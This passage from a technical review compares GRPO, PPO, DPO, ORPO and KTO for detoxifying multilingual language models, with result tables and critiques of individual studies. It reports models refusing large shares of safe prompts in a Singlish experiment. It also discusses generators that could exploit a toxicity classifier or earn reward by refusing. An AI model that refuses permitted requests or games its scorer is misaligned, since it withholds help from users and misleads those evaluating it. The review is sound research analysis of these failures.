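| Llama, supervised on 20%, then GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
| Qwen, five examples in the prompt | 89.12 | 75.23 | 96.42 | 63.91 |
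| Qwen, supervised on all pairs | 90.31 | 83.05 | 90.16 | 66.94 |
| Qwen, supervised on 20%, then GRPO | 93.74 | 83.93 | 87.33 | 68.26 |

Llama trained with GRPO produced far more non-toxic text than Llama trained with supervision on all pairs, and it kept almost as much of the meaning. The reward didn't include fluency, which fell from 93.14 to 88.38 for Llama and also fell for Qwen.

Both GRPO models have a higher J than the human rewrites. Yu and colleagues read this as surpassing human annotators and suggest that the method could replace them in building future datasets, but a higher J is weak evidence that people would prefer the models' rewrites. Llama scores almost the same as the humans on non-toxicity and fluency, and nearly all of the difference is in similarity. The human writers paraphrased more freely, which lowers J even when the paraphrase is good. ParaDetox's BART model, which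 was trained without reinforcement learning, also has a higher J than the humans.

The margin over older systems on this test set is also fragile. Yu and colleagues tried other settings for λ, the similarity filter and the share of supervised data. The chosen setting has the same scores in these comparisons as in the main results, so they seem to have used the same 671 test sentences throughout. The eight alternatives had J scores between 64.5 and 68.5, and seven scored below ParaDetox's BART model. Choosing the best of nine settings on the test sentences makes its J score of 69.61 somewhat optimistic, and they report no repeated runs.

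Results on two other English datasets are more convincing. Yu and colleagues tested the same models, without further training, on samples from the DetoxLLM dataset and a detoxification dataset on Hugging Face.

| Model | DetoxLLM data: STA | SIM | J | Hugging Face data: STA | SIM | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewrites | 97.13 | 44.93 | 42.97 | 60.20 | 74.02 | 40.00 |
| ParaDetox's BART model | 59.27 | 84.20 | 41.43 | 78.00 | 91.92 | 65.50 |
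| DetoxLLM | 95.04 | 49.41 | 46.08 | 94.20 | 61.02 | 55.63 |
| Llama, supervised | 64.49 | 78.46 | 44.47 | 86.40 | 83.88 | 68.73 |
| Llama, supervised, then GRPO | 71.02 | 83.29 | 51.34 | 89.00 | 85.43 | 72.65 |
| Qwen, supervised | 64.49 | 76.45 | 40.57 | 83.20 | 86.02 | 65.60 |
| Qwen, supervised, then GRPO | 73.89 | 79.57 | 51.94 | 91.20 | 84.09 | 71.39 |

GRPO did better than full supervised training in all four comparisons, by 3.9 to 11.4 points of J. On the DetoxLLM data, it improved both non-toxicity and similarity for both models, but more than a quarter of the outputs still counted as toxic. Yu and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to web addresses, usernames and emojis. The DetoxLLM model, which had been trained on similar data, left only 5% of outputs toxic but lost much more of the meaning. A platform that must not publish insults might reasonably prefer it despite its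 lower J.

Yu and colleagues attribute the better generalisation mainly to GRPO. The comparison doesn't isolate it, because the supervised models trained on all the pairs, unfiltered, and the GRPO models started from a filtered fifth. A model trained only on that filtered fifth would be the right control, and they don't report one. They do report what happens to Llama when other parts are missing:

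| Training | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.27 | 52.44 | 98.98 | 30.16 |
| GRPO only | 78.09 | 70.24 | 96.86 | 52.73 |
| Unfiltered supervised data, then GRPO | 94.78 | 82.32 | 87.18 | 67.61 |
| Filtered supervised data, then GRPO | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |

Without a supervised stage, GRPO improved J a great deal but ended far below the full method. Much of its effect was to reduce refusals. When Yu and colleagues only prompted Llama, its safety training led it to refuse 278 of the 671 sentences, and GRPO cut this to 99. They count a refusal as a failure in STA, and the rise in STA from 58 to 78 came entirely from Llama answering more often. Among the sentences it did rewrite, the share counted as non-toxic fell from 99% (391 of 393) before training to 92% (524 of 572) after GRPO alone, though the rewrites became more faithful.

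The reward may also explain why 99 refusals remained. A polite refusal is almost perfectly non-toxic, so with λ = 5 its reward could be 5 × 0.99 + 0.10 = 5.05, compared with 5.35 for the faithful library rewrite and 4.65 for word deletion. In a group without a good rewrite, a refusal could easily have a positive advantage. Logging refusals separately during training would show whether this happens, and giving them a reward of zero would remove the incentive.

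Yu and colleagues also describe their method as the first to apply reinforcement learning to detoxification, although ToxiCleanse RL used PPO for the same task a year earlier. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues make the narrower claim that they are the first to use GRPO to rewrite toxic text, which may well be right.

### PPO for continuations

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* gives a worked recipe for the continuation task, using three English models, the largest of which is the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

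The developers took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and kept only those with a toxicity score above 0.3, because models seldom write toxic text without provocation. On a sample of the prompts, the four small models they tested had average toxicity scores between 0.008 and 0.020. If nearly every continuation is harmless, the rewards hardly differ and provide little training signal. The developers cut each prompt to 10 to 15 tokens, since longer ones led to more toxic continuations, and the model then wrote about 30 more.

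The reward is the "neutral" logit of an English RoBERTa hate-speech classifier. The developers also tried the probability and the logarithm of the toxicity score, and found that training went most smoothly with the raw logit. They give no figures for the alternatives, but the finding fits the earlier argument that a probability flattens out near 0 and 1.

They then tested 400 toxic prompts from a different dataset, with these results:

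| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 29% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 51% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 11% |

Scores vary so much between prompts that the GPT-J result could be due to chance. The standard deviation of GPT-J's scores was 0.30 before training and 0.28 after, so the difference of 0.019 has a standard error of about 0.021 if the two samples are independent. The difference is about five standard errors from zero for GPT-Neo 2.7B and about two and a half for the smallest model.

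Hugging Face suggests improving GPT-J with larger batches and more trainable layers. The developers had made the generator and the reference model share some layers to fit GPT-J on one 40 GB GPU, and PPO couldn't change the shared layers. They also found that the larger models collapsed easily when the learning rate was too high.

A more basic weakness of the test is that its toxicity measure runs, by default, the same RoBERTa classifier as the reward. A generator that learned to exploit the classifier would therefore score as well as one that became less toxic. The recipe also has no term for usefulness, relevance or fluency, so the KL penalty is the only protection against empty continuations. Its developers recommend that later work compare the fairness and diversity of the outputs before and after training.

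### Choosing between PPO and GRPO

GRPO is usually the easier choice for rewriting single sentences. The outputs are short, so generating several for each input takes little compute, and there is no value model to train. GRPO can also draw many comparisons from a small set of toxic sentences, which helps in a language like Amharic. PPO is more useful for long continuations, where a good value model can distinguish the abusive passage from the harmless ones. It is still available in TRL, as Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents.

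One multilingual experiment complicates this division. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) compares the two methods on tool use, where a model has to pass arguments to a program in the user's language. With a weight of 1 on the reward's token-level term, GRPO scored 74.0 on language consistency and PPO 71.1. Raising the weight to 3 lifted GRPO, which has no value model, to 77.7, but PPO fell to 50.8. Yet Wu and colleagues found that PPO worked very well in English with detailed toxicity rewards, given for each sentence. The two studies differ in task, model and reward, so the safest conclusion is that PPO needs more careful tuning when the reward changes.

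There seems to be no published comparison of PPO and GRPO on the same detoxification data, and no 2026 run that trains a detoxification model with either method in several languages. Multilingual GRPO is already common in translation, tool use and mathematical reasoning. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related rewriting task. For languages other than English and Russian, the argument for either algorithm therefore depends on how it works and on results from other tasks.

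### Groups with equal rewards

If all the outputs in a GRPO group have the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group contributes only the KL term to the update. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of passing, all the rewrites in a group of four will get the same result 66% of the time, and in a group of 16, 19% of the time. These percentages are the same if each rewrite has a 10% chance of passing.

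*Rewarding the Unlikely* addresses this problem with a buffer. The program collects samples with nonzero advantages and updates the model only when it has enough of them. In multilingual training, this could change the mix of languages without anyone noticing. If the generator almost always passes in English and almost never in Tatar, both languages will be rare in the buffer, and training will concentrate on languages with intermediate pass rates. The program should therefore count the groups with nonzero advantages in each language. For languages with the lowest pass rates, a graded reward or a lower threshold for passing would help more than extra sampling.

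Yu and colleagues found that J fell when they increased the supervised data from 20% of the pairs to 30% or 40%. Their explanation is that the generator had memorised good answers, so more groups had equal rewards and therefore no contrast. But their reward is continuous, and two different rewrites would rarely get exactly the same score. J also fell by only about two points, which might be due to variation between runs.

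### Temperature, memory and the KL penalty

A higher sampling temperature makes the outputs in a group more varied. The program divides each token's logit by the temperature before converting the logits into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%. Over 15 such choices, the chance of picking the more likely token every time falls from 21% to 1.3%.

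Yu and colleagues used groups of four samples at a temperature of 2.0. The high temperature makes the samples differ more, but it also makes broken sentences and words from other languages more likely. This evidently worked in English with a strong model. For a language the generator writes less well, a temperature near 1 and a larger group would be a safer start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than PPO, because GRPO's learning signal comes only from comparing samples within the group. Training runs on mathematics have used 64 samples per prompt.

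GRPO mainly saves memory. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB. PPO with a full-sized value model needs three copies (generator, reference and value model), or 48 GB. GRPO doesn't use a value model, so it needs 32 GB. The real gap is wider because the value model also needs memory for gradients and optimiser data while it trains. PPO can avoid most of this extra memory by adding a small value output to the generator instead, but this is somewhat less accurate.

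LoRA reduces memory use further with either algorithm by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. Switching these matrices off recovers the reference model, so the policy and the reference model can share one copy of the large weights. Yu and colleagues used LoRA and ran all their experiments on a single A800 GPU.

Dropping the KL penalty would also save the memory and computation used by the reference model. *LANG* does this in multilingual reasoning by setting β to 0, and describes it as common practice. Its reward includes a check of whether the final answer is correct, which is hard to pass with nonsense. A toxicity classifier is much easier to mislead, and in both ToxiCleanse RL and the TRL recipe only the KL penalty kept the generated text sensible. There is therefore good reason to keep the penalty when training for detoxification. Yu and colleagues don't state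 their β, so anyone repeating their experiment has to look for it in their code or in the defaults of their TRL version.

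## Training from preference pairs instead: DPO, ORPO and KTO

PPO and GRPO need a scorer that can rate every new output during training, whereas preference optimisation uses a fixed set of judgements collected beforehand. Each judgement usually covers two outputs for the same input and labels the better one. For "Only an idiot would close the library on Sundays", the better output could be the faithful rewrite and the worse one the near copy, which still contains "idiot". Training resembles ordinary supervised training because the generator produces no new text during the process.

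### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same KL-penalised objective that PPO and GRPO pursue. For a single input x, some algebra turns that objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

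with

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Only the last term on the right, the KL divergence, depends on the generator π. It is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible generator. Its probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and divided by Z, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

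Suppose the reference model writes the near copy 80% of the time and the faithful rewrite 20%, and their rewards are 1.17 and 1.75, as before. The optimal generator then writes the faithful rewrite 98.8% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 31% of the time at β = 1.

For a real model nobody can compute Z, which sums over every possible output. DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

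$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The next ingredient is a model of how people choose between two outputs. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of preferring output y_w to output y_l as σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both outputs belong to the same input, so the Z terms cancel. Putting the generator π_θ in place of π* and making the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss for one pair:

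$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

### The loss for one pair

In this invented example, the faithful rewrite is the better output, the near copy is the worse one, and β is 0.1.

| Stage | Probability of faithful rewrite | Probability of near copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
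| Start (same as reference) | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.693 |
| Intended change | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.564 |
| Both fall | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 0.595 |

At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5. In the second row the ratios are 4 and 0.25. Their logarithms differ by 2.77, and the loss is −log σ(0.277).

The third row shows a weakness of DPO. The loss has improved even though the faithful rewrite has become half as likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs. The lost probability must go to other outputs, and if no pair includes "I hope you have a lovely weekend", the loss doesn't penalize the generator for writing it. Anyone training with DPO should therefore track the probability of the better outputs as well as the loss.

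Each pair's weight in training depends on how wrong the generator still is about it. The weight is 0.5 in the first row and 0.43 in the second. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the generator degenerate.

A small β allows a lot of drift, as in PPO. For the formula to predict that people choose the faithful rewrite over the near copy 90% of the time, the ratio of the rewrite's probability to the near copy's has to rise by a factor of 9 at β = 1 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1.

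### ORPO: no reference model

DPO usually follows a separate supervised stage and needs the reference model throughout. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) combined the two stages and dropped the reference model. They had noticed that supervised fine-tuning of a small English model on only the better responses in a dialogue dataset made the worse responses more likely too. This problem is probably worse in detoxification, because a toxic sentence and its rewrite often differ by a word or two.

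ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) adds a second term to the supervised loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\alpha\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \mathrm{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

Here P(y) is the geometric mean of the output's token probabilities, and α is the weight of the new term. Copying is easy, so suppose P is 0.7 for the near copy and 0.6 for the faithful rewrite, which gives odds of 2.33 and 1.5. The supervised loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and the odds-ratio loss is 0.94. With α = 0.1, the total loss is 0.60.

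The supervised term also guards against the failure in the third row above, because it rises whenever the better output becomes less likely. But ORPO has no KL penalty, so it relies mainly on this term to keep the generator's text sensible.

ORPO takes less compute than DPO because it runs each pair through one model instead of two, which halves the number of forward passes. Hong and colleagues compared the methods on English dialogue, using a reward model to score the answers. ORPO's answers scored higher than PPO's 66% to 79% of the time, depending on model size. They scored higher than DPO's 42% of the time with a 125-million-parameter model and 71% of the time with a 1.3-billion-parameter one. The reward model scored general answer quality, so these results don't establish which method reduces toxicity most. ORPO's answers to the same prompt were also more alike than DPO's, which could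 be a drawback for a team planning to continue with GRPO, because GRPO learns from differences between answers.

SmurfCat, a team in the 2024 PAN competition, used ORPO for multilingual rewriting. The team made extra parallel data by machine translation, filtered it, and fine-tuned several multilingual models on it, including mT0 and Aya. It then applied ORPO to its final model, which has 3.7 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to replace supervised training, but SmurfCat used it afterward. SmurfCat's results were the best reported for Ukrainian at the time and close to the best for the other languages. Because these results are for the complete system, ORPO's contribution can't be separated from that of the extra translated data.

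ORPO also needs a worse output for every input. In rewriting, the easiest choice is the toxic source sentence, but this only trains the generator not to copy its input. Using a polite rewrite that changes the meaning would train the generator to preserve meaning.

### KTO: single labels instead of pairs

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) doesn't need pairs at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each training example is an input, one output, and a label of good or bad. If ℓ is the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) for that output, the loss is

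$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\ell-z_0))\big]\ \text{for a good output},\qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\ell))\big]\ \text{for a bad one}$$

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the generator has drifted overall from the reference model. The program computes it by pairing inputs with outputs from other examples, because generating new samples would be slow.

With both weights at 1, a good output starts with a loss of 0.5. If it becomes four times as likely, ℓ is 1.39. With z₀ at 0.4 and β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.475. If general drift has also raised z₀ to 1.39, the loss is back at 0.5, because an increase in ℓ that only matches the generator's overall drift does not reduce the loss.

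The three methods need different data:

| Method | One training example | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Input, better output, worse output | Yes |
| ORPO | Input, better output, worse output | No |
| KTO | Input, one output, good or bad label | Yes |

Suppose an Amharic speaker has time to label 2,000 outputs. KTO can use all of them. To get pairs from the same number of labels, the speaker could label two outputs for each of 1,000 inputs, keeping only the inputs with one toxic and one non-toxic output. If the two outputs are independent, this gives about 500 pairs when half of all outputs are toxic, but only about 180 when 10% are. Asking the speaker which of two outputs is better would produce more pairs, but many would compare two harmless texts.

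KTO can also cope with a large imbalance between good and bad examples. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples before training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO, it still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full set. GPT-4 judged the models' English answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. The researchers usually weight the examples so that the good ones together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones, but they suggest that giving the bad ones more total weight may work better for preventing toxicity. With 1,000 good and 4,000 bad outputs, and the weight on each bad output (λ_U) set to 1, the usual weight on each good output (λ_D) is 4 to 6. Giving the bad outputs more total weight means setting λ_D below 4.

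KTO also largely ignores examples that are extremely hard for the generator to fit, which helps because many of them are labelling mistakes. But it might ignore a rare insult that the generator keeps writing, too.

DPO can fail to follow the majority when annotators disagree. If 60% of them prefer a neutral wording and 40% an edgier one, DPO with β = 0.1 raises the odds of the neutral wording by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which is normally enough to make it the more likely output. At β = 1 the factor is only 1.5, so if the reference model wrote the edgier wording twice as often, the trained generator would still produce it more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that KTO with equal weights shifts the balance towards the majority's choice here.

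### The Singlish experiment

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training, DPO and KTO in Singlish, an English creole that draws on Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. They started from SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for Southeast Asian languages.

Their data came from Singaporean forum comments already labeled safe or unsafe. They turned the comments into prompts with 21 templates, such as a request to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. For unsafe prompts, GPT-4o wrote refusals as the good responses, and SEA-Lion's own answers were the bad ones. For safe prompts, SEA-Lion's answer was the good response and there was no bad one. DPO could therefore use only the unsafe prompts, while KTO used both kinds. Each model trained on 25,000 samples.

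The test used 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts. LionGuard, a classifier for Singlish, measured toxicity. A separate classifier and a list of typical opening phrases identified refusals.

| Model | Toxic responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Lion | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised (SFT) | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
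| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| KTO-S | 5.1% | 75.2% | 3.9% |
| SFT, then KTO-S | 8.5% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

The abstract reports a 99% reduction in Singlish toxicity, and the 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues repeats that figure for SFT followed by KTO, but the table doesn't support it. Toxic responses fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%, and even the lowest rate in the table is a 90% reduction. The 99% seems to come from refusals. The share of unsafe prompts that the model didn't refuse fell from 90.7% to 0.4%, and Lim and colleagues describe the rise in refusals as a 99.5% improvement.

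Supervised training alone had already cut toxic responses to 9.8%, and adding KTO lowered the rate by about one more percentage point. KTO's clearer advantage over DPO was that the model refused fewer safe prompts, but much of that advantage came from the training data. When Lim and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts for KTO, the model refused 30.6% of safe ones, more than it did with DPO after the same supervised stage. A team using DPO could probably avoid these refusals by including pairs for safe prompts in which a good answer is preferred to an unnecessary refusal.

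The remaining toxicity is also odd, because if 8.7% of responses were toxic and 99.6% were refusals, at least 8.3% were both. LionGuard may have flagged refusals as toxic because they mentioned the offensive terms, especially as GPT-4o had a list of harmful Singlish words to help it write the refusals. If so, the true toxicity rate could be below 8.7%, and KTO alone might look better than the combined method partly because it refused less often.

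Either way, the models learned mainly to refuse. Refusing may suit an assistant facing abusive prompts, but a rewriting model trained this way would refuse the sentences it is meant to rewrite. The combined model's scores on general benchmarks fell by about 3% on average, with a larger drop in instruction following, from 78.7 to 71.5.

Lim and colleagues developed KTO-S after seeing sudden jumps in the KL divergence during training. In standard KTO, an output whose probability has already risen a lot (a large ℓ) can get a larger update when general drift (z₀) is larger. KTO-S replaces ℓ − z₀ with ℓ + z₀ when ℓ is positive, and keeps ℓ − z₀ when ℓ is negative. For example, suppose a good output has ℓ = 10, with β = 0.1, and z₀ rises from 5 to 10. Leaving out the other factors in the update, its size rises slightly under standard KTO, from 0.235 to 0.250, and falls under KTO-S, from 0.149 to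 0.105.

Lim and colleagues report that KTO-S converges faster and with smaller swings in the KL divergence. After supervised training, however, it refused four times as many safe prompts as standard KTO (4.1% against 1.0%). Lim and colleagues used the same learning rate for DPO and KTO, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate ten times higher for KTO in models of this size, so some of the differences between the algorithms may be due to tuning.

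### Who labels the pairs

DPO, ORPO and KTO remove the scorer from the training loop, but they still need labels. If a classifier picks the better output, it is still acting as a toxicity scorer, and the generator learns its mistakes. For example, Perspective would often pick the Hindi insult it scored at 0.10 as the better output in a pair.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) illustrates how the choice of labeller affects DPO's results. It compares labels from an ordinary text classifier with labels from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The toxicity rate fell from 0.23 before training to 0.11 with the text classifier and to 0.14 or 0.15 with probes.

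Rules that make preference pairs automatically can also mislabel them. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) treats every rewritten sentence as better than the toxic original, so it needs no annotators, but a rewrite that changes the meaning would still count as better. The Singlish study used SEA-Lion's answers to unsafe prompts as the rejected responses. Lim and colleagues describe no check of the individual answers, and LionGuard rated about half of SEA-Lion's answers to similar test prompts as non-toxic. If the training prompts drew similar answers, many pairs taught the model to prefer a refusal to a harmless answer.

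Preference pairs also discard the size of the difference between two responses. Toxicity scores of 0.95 and 0.02 produce the same label as scores of 0.51 and 0.49, although the second difference may be only noise. Dropping pairs with a small gap is an easy precaution. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 filtered examples of translated preference data worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, though for general alignment rather than toxicity. Other researchers try to avoid needing pairs in every language, either by relying on transfer from English DPO or by using methods such as MPO, which compares reward gaps across languages.

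Preference methods have their strongest advantage in languages with poor classifiers, where native speakers are the best labellers. Native speakers can label a few thousand outputs before training starts, but they could not have rated the roughly 220,000 in Yu and colleagues' GRPO run.

### What fixed data gains and loses

Training from fixed data is usually more stable, and it is simpler because it needs no sampling, value model or calls to a scorer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists these as DPO's main benefits. The memory saving is limited for DPO and KTO because they keep two models, as GRPO does, whereas ORPO needs only one.

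The main disadvantage of DPO is that it gets no feedback on what the generator is writing now. If the generator starts putting "With all due respect" before every insult, GRPO can penalise the habit as soon as it appears, provided the scorer recognises it. DPO can't, because its pairs came from an earlier model. But DPO also doesn't keep searching for text that a faulty scorer scores too highly. A compromise is to train in rounds, each time sampling from the current generator, labelling the new outputs and training on them. This brings back some of the work that DPO avoids, but a team can inspect each batch of labels before using it.

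Preference training also doesn't necessarily remove what a model has learned about toxic language. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO changes the likelihood of outputs but leaves in place the internal features that distinguish toxic text. It proposes a pairwise method, REPO, which erases those features so that adaptive prompts or light fine-tuning can't easily bring the toxicity back. PPO and GRPO also work on output probabilities, so they probably share this limitation.

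Few studies compare these methods directly with PPO or GRPO on toxicity. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of English text better than PPO, and sentiment resembles toxicity in that a classifier can score it. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) reports better safety scores after GRPO at three model sizes, but it omits a full comparison with PPO or DPO for lack of resources and only speculates that PPO would eventually reach a similar reward. The choice in a given language therefore depends mostly on the data available. GRPO makes more sense with a scorer that has passed the tests described earlier, and KTO or DPO with a few thousand reliable human labels.

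## Deciding which languages to train in

A team that needs a model to behave well in several languages may not need training data in all of them. The option that takes the least work is to train in English and rely on the effect carrying over to the other languages. The one that takes the most is to train in every language, using native data where it exists and translations elsewhere. A third option is to use the model's behaviour in a language it handles well as the target for languages it handles less well.

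Most of the evidence on toxic wording concerns the first plan. Experiments with the other two mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or solves reasoning problems. A model could refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still insult people, so those results are only indirect evidence about detoxification.

### English-only training, tested in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on English data only, using 24,576 prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They tested the models on roughly 1,000 RTP-LX prompts in each of 17 languages, including English, sampling 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt and scoring them with Perspective API. The table gives averages over the 17 languages.

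| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

With 25 continuations per prompt, a toxicity probability of 3.9% is very low. mGPT's average toxicity fell from 0.121 to 0.028. (The paper's text garbles the figures for expected maximum toxicity, but its table gives a fall from 0.502 to 0.157.)

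The larger models improved less. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training method, since they updated all the weights of the two smallest models but, for the rest, trained small added matrices that made up under 2% of the trainable parameters. Perplexity rose by 13% to 37%, and a higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but made perplexity even worse.

These results are better than earlier work would suggest. Several studies had found that training models in English to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly to other languages, even Chinese, which has a lot of data.

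### Why English training affects other languages

To find the cause, Li and colleagues examined the neurons in mGPT, which has 8,192 in each layer. A neuron responds to particular patterns in the text so far and, when active, makes certain next words more likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier on English comments to find the direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to toxicity. They then picked the 100 neurons whose effects pointed most closely in that direction. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

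These neurons promoted words from many languages. One neuron raised the probability of sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. Turning down all 36, out of 196,608 in the model, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of them made the model continue harmless openings such as "I want to" with obscenities in Chinese, French and Spanish. The 36 neurons were active on toxic prompts in many languages before DPO, and their activity dropped in all 17 after DPO.

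The interventions are good evidence that a few shared neurons can produce toxic text in many languages. They don't establish that DPO works mainly by making those neurons less active, because DPO also changed the rest of the model. The search also started from English comments and prompts, so it would have missed a neuron that responds only to Hindi abuse. Insults with no English counterpart are most likely to depend on such neurons, and English training might not affect them.

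### Which languages benefit

In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and most in Romance and Germanic languages. Li and colleagues could partly predict these differences from how accurately sentences could be matched with their English translations using only the model's internal representations. Matching accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

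That predictor has not worked well in other models. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, applied DPO with the same English dataset to Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B, and to their base versions. Toxicity fell in English and in the other languages for every model. But the similarity between a language's sentence representations and those of English predicted the size of the reduction only for Gemma 2, and for Aya Expanse, greater similarity went with a smaller reduction.

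The amount of text in a language was a better predictor. Neplenbroek and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, to approximate its share of pretraining data. Languages with more text benefited more, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in strength for all the models except the Aya ones. Similarity to English in language family, geography or syntax had no significant correlation with the benefit. Dutch was among the languages that benefited most in mGPT but did poorly on average in the later experiment. Because results vary this much, a small test of the actual model in the target language is more useful than any of these predictors.

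### What English-only training costs

Neplenbroek and colleagues also prompted the models with harmless sentences from Tatoeba, a public collection of translated examples, and checked whether the continuations stayed in the same language. After DPO, Llama 3.1 stayed in the prompt's language less often, while the two Aya models kept to the right language but became less fluent. Toxicity had also fallen most in these three models. In one example, Llama 3.1's reply to a German prompt was not abusive, but it contained no German.

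However, switching languages doesn't explain the fall in toxicity. The toxicity figures counted only continuations in the prompt's language, and including continuations in other languages barely changed them. Neplenbroek and colleagues still recommend detoxifying a model in the language where people will use it, especially when that language has little pretraining data.

Examples in both papers suggest that the models learned to treat an abusive opening as a quotation, since they often continued it with a news report about whoever had said it. After Li and colleagues' training, mGPT did this in Spanish as well as in English. This is a reasonable way to continue a toxic prompt, but it would not work for rewriting, because quoting an insult does not remove it. Neither paper tested rewriting, so English-only training remains unproven for that task.

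### Supervised training transfers less reliably

The result seems to depend on showing the model what to avoid. Toxicity rose when Neplenbroek and colleagues used ordinary supervised training on 95,000 non-toxic English comments, and also when they trained on only the non-toxic continuations from the DPO dataset. The second test is more informative because it used the same good examples as DPO and left out only the rejected ones. Its result fits the observation behind ORPO that training on good responses alone can also make bad ones more likely.

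Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, are more optimistic about supervised training. They fine-tuned four models on 300 neutral sentences from the nine-language rewriting dataset, all in one language, then asked the models to complete sentences in other languages. Before training, Aya Expanse's average toxicity on toxic sentences was 23 out of 100. Spanish training lowered this by 10.4 points and German training by 9.3, but three of the seven training languages raised it.

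On neutral sentences, the same model started with an average toxicity of 10.5, and training on neutral text raised it by 1 to 13 points, whichever language was used. Another model, mT5, improved by 14 to 15 points on the toxic sentences regardless of the training language, but its perplexity got worse. Such similar improvements look more like a general change in the model's output than transfer between particular languages.

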